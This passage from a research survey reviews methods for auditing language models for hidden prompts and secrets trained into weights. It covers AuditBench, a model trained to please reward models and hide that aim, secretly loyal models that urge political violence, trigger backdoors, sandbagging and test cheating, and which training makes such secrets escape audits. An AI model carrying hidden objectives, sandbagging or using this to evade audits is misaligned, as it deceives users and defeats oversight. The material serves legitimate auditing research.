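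PHLE can test only the instructions an auditor thinks of, while a backward model's estimates depend on its prior. Using them together could reduce both problems. Suppose an auditor gives a backward model with the web's prior one glowing paragraph from the shopping assistant. The model assigns "hide a defect" a posterior of only 0.19%, because web text rarely contains such instructions. But in 1,000 independent samples, it has an 85% chance of proposing that instruction at least once. The auditor can then use a forward model to score the instruction on every answer collected, and replace the web's prior with a more realistic one.

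This differs from BayesPrompt, which also starts from a backward model's guess but then edits it to suit a single answer. Amram suggests using SALVE to narrow down the hypotheses, which would require the target's weights or those of a similar model. A backward model could narrow them down for a closed product, but neither Amram nor Hu and colleagues tested that combination.

In a long list of hypotheses, some wrong ones will score well by luck. If the likelihoods are correct, the chance that a given wrong hypothesis scores at least t times as high as the true one is at most 1/t. Among 1,000 wrong hypotheses, one might therefore score 1,000 times as high as the true one. If the scores are uncalibrated, that limit doesn't hold. The auditor should use some of the answers to choose a few finalists, then compare them on fresh answers. This also keeps calibration manageable, because the auditor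 has to run the target only under the finalists.

A forward model can also help the auditor choose new questions when the remaining guesses predict the existing answers equally well, as promotion and concealment do for glowing paragraphs. The auditor can run the model under each guess on many possible questions, then ask the product the ones where the answers differ most.

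## Secrets trained into a model

Most of the hidden instructions discussed so far were in a prompt. A developer, or anyone who tampers with the training data, can also train a behavior into a model's weights, which leaves no hidden prompt to recover. If fine-tuning taught the shopping assistant to conceal a heater's defect, the only text before its answer is the customer's question, and an auditor who recovers that question perfectly learns nothing about the secret.

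Research on inversion mostly leaves out secrets trained into a model. Ye and colleagues, for example, define the attacker's goal as recovering a hidden user or system prompt. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that such secrets deserve more attention, because a model could advance the interests of a foreign state or a company executive without its users knowing. It cites a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

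To find out which auditing methods work, researchers train secrets into models themselves and then check whether auditors can find them.

### A model that pleases its graders

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores replies as human raters might. In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors outside those 47, which suggests it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit to this objective.

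Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three identified the objective, mainly by finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. The fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed. Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, but the result is discouraging for outside auditors, who rarely see training data.

The best-performing team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder to find suspicious features in the model's internal states, and these led to the revealing documents. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text about AI systems with concerning behaviors worked just as well, so the team's success may not show that the method can extract knowledge a model is hiding.

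The autoencoder was more useful when the auditor started from a symptom, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the training data with that recipe finds only more recipes. But features about reward-model errors were active while the model wrote such a recipe. By switching these features on and off, the researchers confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

The researchers also had the model write both sides of a conversation. It had been trained to keep its objective secret in the assistant's replies, but the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed the objective. The researchers caution that this and their other techniques may have worked partly because the training documents discussed the objective explicitly.

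### A word, an instruction and a user's gender

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of models that use a piece of information but deny having it. The first plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never writes the word, which appears nowhere in its training data. The second obeys an instruction in its prompt that looks like random characters because it is encoded in Base64. The third answers every question as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man), because all the relevant training examples fit users of that gender.

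The researchers gave a small language model the results of each auditing technique and had it guess the secret. The best technique was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the assistant's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the target model continues. A variant has the target complete a user's message instead. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, these techniques revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, although a random guess gets the gender right half the time. No technique helped much with the secret word until the researchers combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language.

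Techniques that read internal states also helped, but less. One was the logit lens, which shows what tokens the model would predict if a middle layer were its last. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, so its internal states may not contain the secret when it refuses.

The study also applied the white-box techniques to the original models, before any secret training. This didn't help the guesser, except with Base64, which the original model could already partly decode. An earlier draft of the study made these techniques look unrealistically effective, because two of the training sets contained little besides the secret. The final versions of those sets include ten times as much unrelated chat.

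### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behavior in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. The weaker method used replies with the confessions removed, and the stronger one also penalized the original confessions.

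The auditor in these tests is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Its instructions state that the target has a planted behavior. It investigates, makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. The table shows average success rates for the agent with ordinary chat alone and with selected tools.

| Tool | What it does | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | Lets the agent talk to the target and set its system prompt | Text | 35.5% |
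| Text completion, many prompts | Has the target continue text outside the chat format | Text | 58.0% |
| User messages, many prompts | Has the target write the user's side | Text | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts | Writes the start of the target's reply | Text | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies conversations from an automated auditing program | Text | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the target's internal states toward honesty | Internal states | 22.3% |

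The three best tools use another model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone, and the agent often didn't use them. These tools need only text, but an ordinary chat window doesn't support them, so someone auditing a public product may be limited to the first row.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the secret. When they used invented documents, text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time, whichever way they trained the model not to confess. When they used example conversations and the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or change internal states helped only with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. Average success on those models rose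 from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the same tools lowered it on models with the stronger training. An attacker has no obvious reason to train on documents that describe the secret, so the lower success rates are probably a better guide to deliberate tampering.

Useful evidence doesn't always lead to the right answer. One of the models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests check for. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about code and missed the cheating.

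### Loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models encourage users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, only if the user already has extreme views and the act would benefit that politician. The training data also included conversations where the user was not extreme or the act would benefit someone else, and in these the model refused. The trained models showed this loyalty in about 70% of conversations that met both conditions, but in at most 2.5% of those without an extreme user and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

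The researchers audited these models and four variants with five text-only techniques, including direct questions, prefilling and having the model write user messages. When the auditor didn't know which politician the model favored, none of 3,150 replies revealed the loyalty, even though in a third of those attempts the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger the behavior. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result was 5 successes in 30 attempts. Petri couldn't reliably distinguish the tampered models from the originals, whether or not the auditor knew the name.

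An auditor who knew both conditions could bring out the behavior, but clean models sometimes behaved the same way. The smallest tampered model seemed loyal in 40% of Petri's conversations, down from 70% before tampering. Changing the politician's name was more informative. In text-only tests of the 7-billion-parameter model, 18% of replies showed loyalty to the right politician, compared with 4% to 8% for four others.

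The training data was again more revealing than the model. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning samples of the data were. When one example in eight was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, three samples received the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned.

### What a backward model would return

Nobody appears to have tested a backward model, or an inverse model that recovers prompts, on any of these secret-keeping models, so any account of what one would find is a prediction. AuditBench's 13 tool configurations do not include either, and Pfau and colleagues tested their backward model on toxic statements, not planted secrets. In the closest test, by Shen and colleagues, backdoored models could barely name their triggers after training on reversed data.

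The model that assumes its user is a woman is a promising case. Suppose it recommends dresses when asked what to wear to a wedding. A backward model that sees only this answer might generate "I'm a woman. What should I wear to a wedding?" The user never mentioned gender, so this doesn't match the real prompt, but it does describe the secret. An auditor could ask 100 such questions, count the recovered prompts that mention a woman, and compare that count with the original model's. Similarly, a reply in Polish to a question in English might lead a backward model to generate "Answer in Polish". That would reveal what the encoded instruction means, but not its exact characters.

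An inverse model fitted to the tampered target could do worse at this than one fitted to a normal chatbot. Suppose one omelette request in 1,000 asks for chocolate, and a normal chatbot always follows such requests but adds chocolate unasked to one omelette in 10,000. If the normal chatbot gives a recipe for a chocolate omelette, the probability that the user asked for chocolate is 91%, by Bayes' rule. If a tampered model adds chocolate to half of all omelettes, the probability is only 0.2%.

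The investigator in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* ideally approximates the posterior for one particular target. If it were fitted to the tampered model, it would correctly return a plain request for an omelette, and the auditor would see nothing odd. An inverse model fitted to a normal chatbot would return a request for chocolate, which the auditor would notice the user never made. A clean model's likelihood is therefore better for noticing behavior that the prompt doesn't explain, even though the target's own likelihood is best for recovering the prompt.

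Even a good description of the behavior would not give the reason for it, since nothing in a chocolate omelette points to reward models.

Some planted secrets began as prompts. AuditBench generated example conversations using a Claude model whose system prompt described the behavior, then trained Llama to behave that way without the prompt. A method that recovers system prompts from many outputs might find something close to the original, and Amram found that a hidden trait remained detectable after a second model learned it from the first one's outputs. But Llama only imitates Claude, so there may be no prompt that would make Llama without this training behave in exactly the same way. Hu and colleagues' proof that the true prompt fits best doesn't cover this case.

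A backward model will probably recover an ordinary-looking prompt from an ordinary-looking output. The narrowly loyal models answer nearly all users much as the original models would, so a backward model would mostly return ordinary questions. The reply "I have no information about your gender" doesn't help either, because the model would give it whichever gender it assumes. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hidden objective can determine a model's outputs without leaving a trace that a monitor reading those outputs can see.

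### Triggers missing from the samples

Training an inverse model on the target's own samples does not help it find a trigger that those samples never contain. If q(x | y) is the probability that the inverse model gives prompt x after seeing output y, training maximizes

average of log q(x | y) over all pairs (x, y) in the training set

Pairs outside the training set don't affect this average. If no training prompt contains the trigger, training never rewards the inverse model for writing it, and training on other prompts tends to lower its probability. The set also has no examples of what the target writes after the trigger. When the auditor supplies such an output, the inverse model can only extrapolate from the outputs it was trained on, and will probably return an ordinary prompt that fits the topic.

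Collecting more samples may not help if the trigger is rare, but the auditor could have the target write the prompts, as Microsoft's backdoor scanner does. In AuditBench, the agent rarely identified the models that give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback when it could only chat with them. When a tool made these models write user messages, they produced users who said they were from Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behavior in the second model by computing the loss only on the assistant's messages, so this training never directly rewarded it for writing such users. An inverse model could learn from these user messages, paired with the target's replies. But this won't always work. Lamerton and Roger also had their models write user messages, and found nothing unless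 they named the politician.

### Describing a secret from the weights

Another approach is to work backward from a model's weights to the behavior it was trained to have. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that the forward task is easy, since anyone can choose a behavior and train a model to have it. So they made thousands of such examples and used them to learn the reverse.

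The researchers fine-tuned each model to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a secret code, or trigger. They used 4,660 of these models to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights meant to make any of the models correctly answer the question "What topic have you been trained on?" On 100 new topics, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy. Guesses based on the models' responses to 20 ordinary questions, without the adapter, averaged 1.38. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character that had not appeared in the adapter's training. However, it did poorly at identifying triggers.

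*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a pool of about 600 models with more varied behaviors. On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The current version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for its own best tool, so the adapter's lead may have nearly disappeared. On a copy of Anthropic's reward-model pleaser, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 behaviors, compared with two without it, but never the objective behind them.

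The adapter also had trouble with triggers. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on nine models that comply with harmful requests if the user encrypts them. It exposed this behavior in seven models at least once in five runs, but never mentioned the cipher. The cipher's name had appeared only in user messages, which the models were not trained to predict.

Two studies from November 2026 extend this work. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) created extra training examples by averaging the weights of pairs of models. This raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that an auditor can often read one of a trigger's tokens from the weights without running the suspect model, though an attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

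### An audit with controls

AuditBench's success rates don't measure how often a tool would report a planted behavior in a model that has none, because all 56 models have one. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to two models that sandbag (deliberately do badly on tests). The adapter reported sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from these models, but also in 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that don't sandbag. An auditor who didn't know this false-positive rate might take a rate of 16% as evidence of sandbagging.

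An audit for secrets in the weights could measure its own error rates as follows:

1. Make clean controls by fine-tuning copies of the base model on the same kind of data as the suspect, but without a secret. The base model alone isn't a sufficient control, because a tool might react to any fine-tuning.
2. Plant known secrets of the suspected kind in other copies, using more than one training method. Ready-made examples include the AuditBench models and the copy of Anthropic's model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released.
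3. Mix the clean and tampered models and run the tool on them without telling the auditor which is which. For a backward model, the score could be how often its recovered prompts contain a request that the real prompts didn't.
4. Replay each recovered prompt or suspected trigger on the model it came from and on known clean models. Then change one detail, such as the politician's name, and see whether the behavior stops.
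5. Use half of the models to choose the score that will count as an alarm, and use the other half to measure the error rates. No secret should appear in both halves, or the rates will look too good for a new kind of secret.
6. Run the same procedure on the suspect without changing anything.

Researchers have already used parts of this procedure. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team fine-tuned five models, only some of which sandbagged, and a second team could not reliably identify those that did. Ashuach and colleagues used a clean control model to set their monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of clean outputs. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Li, Phuong and Tan fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes, after which it also tended to confess hidden objectives when questioned. When it had no hidden objective, it falsely confessed to one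 at most 1% of the time. But the hidden objectives were in the system prompt, so this rate may not apply to secrets in the weights.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even a fairly accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose a tool flags 90% of tampered models and 5% of clean ones, and 1 model in 100 is tampered. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 models.

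| | Tampered | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. An alarm is still useful, since it raises the probability of tampering from 1% to about 15%, while no alarm lowers it to about 0.1%. The starting figure of 1 in 100 is an assumption, because nobody knows how common tampering is. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct.

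Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct alarms much more than catching the last few tampered models does. If the tool flagged every tampered model but just as many clean ones as now, 17% of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught 90% of tampered models but flagged only 0.5% of clean ones, 65% of its alarms would be correct.

Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely takes many clean control models. One false alarm among 20 clean models is a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 25%. Ten false alarms among 200 give the same rate with a narrower interval, from 2.4% to 9%. Even then, the share of alarms that are correct could be from about 9% to 27%.

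If a second test with the same error rates also gave an alarm, the probability of tampering would rise from 15% to 77%, provided the two tests made independent errors. Two tests that use the same outputs are likely to share some errors, so the second test should use different evidence where possible, such as the training data or the weights.
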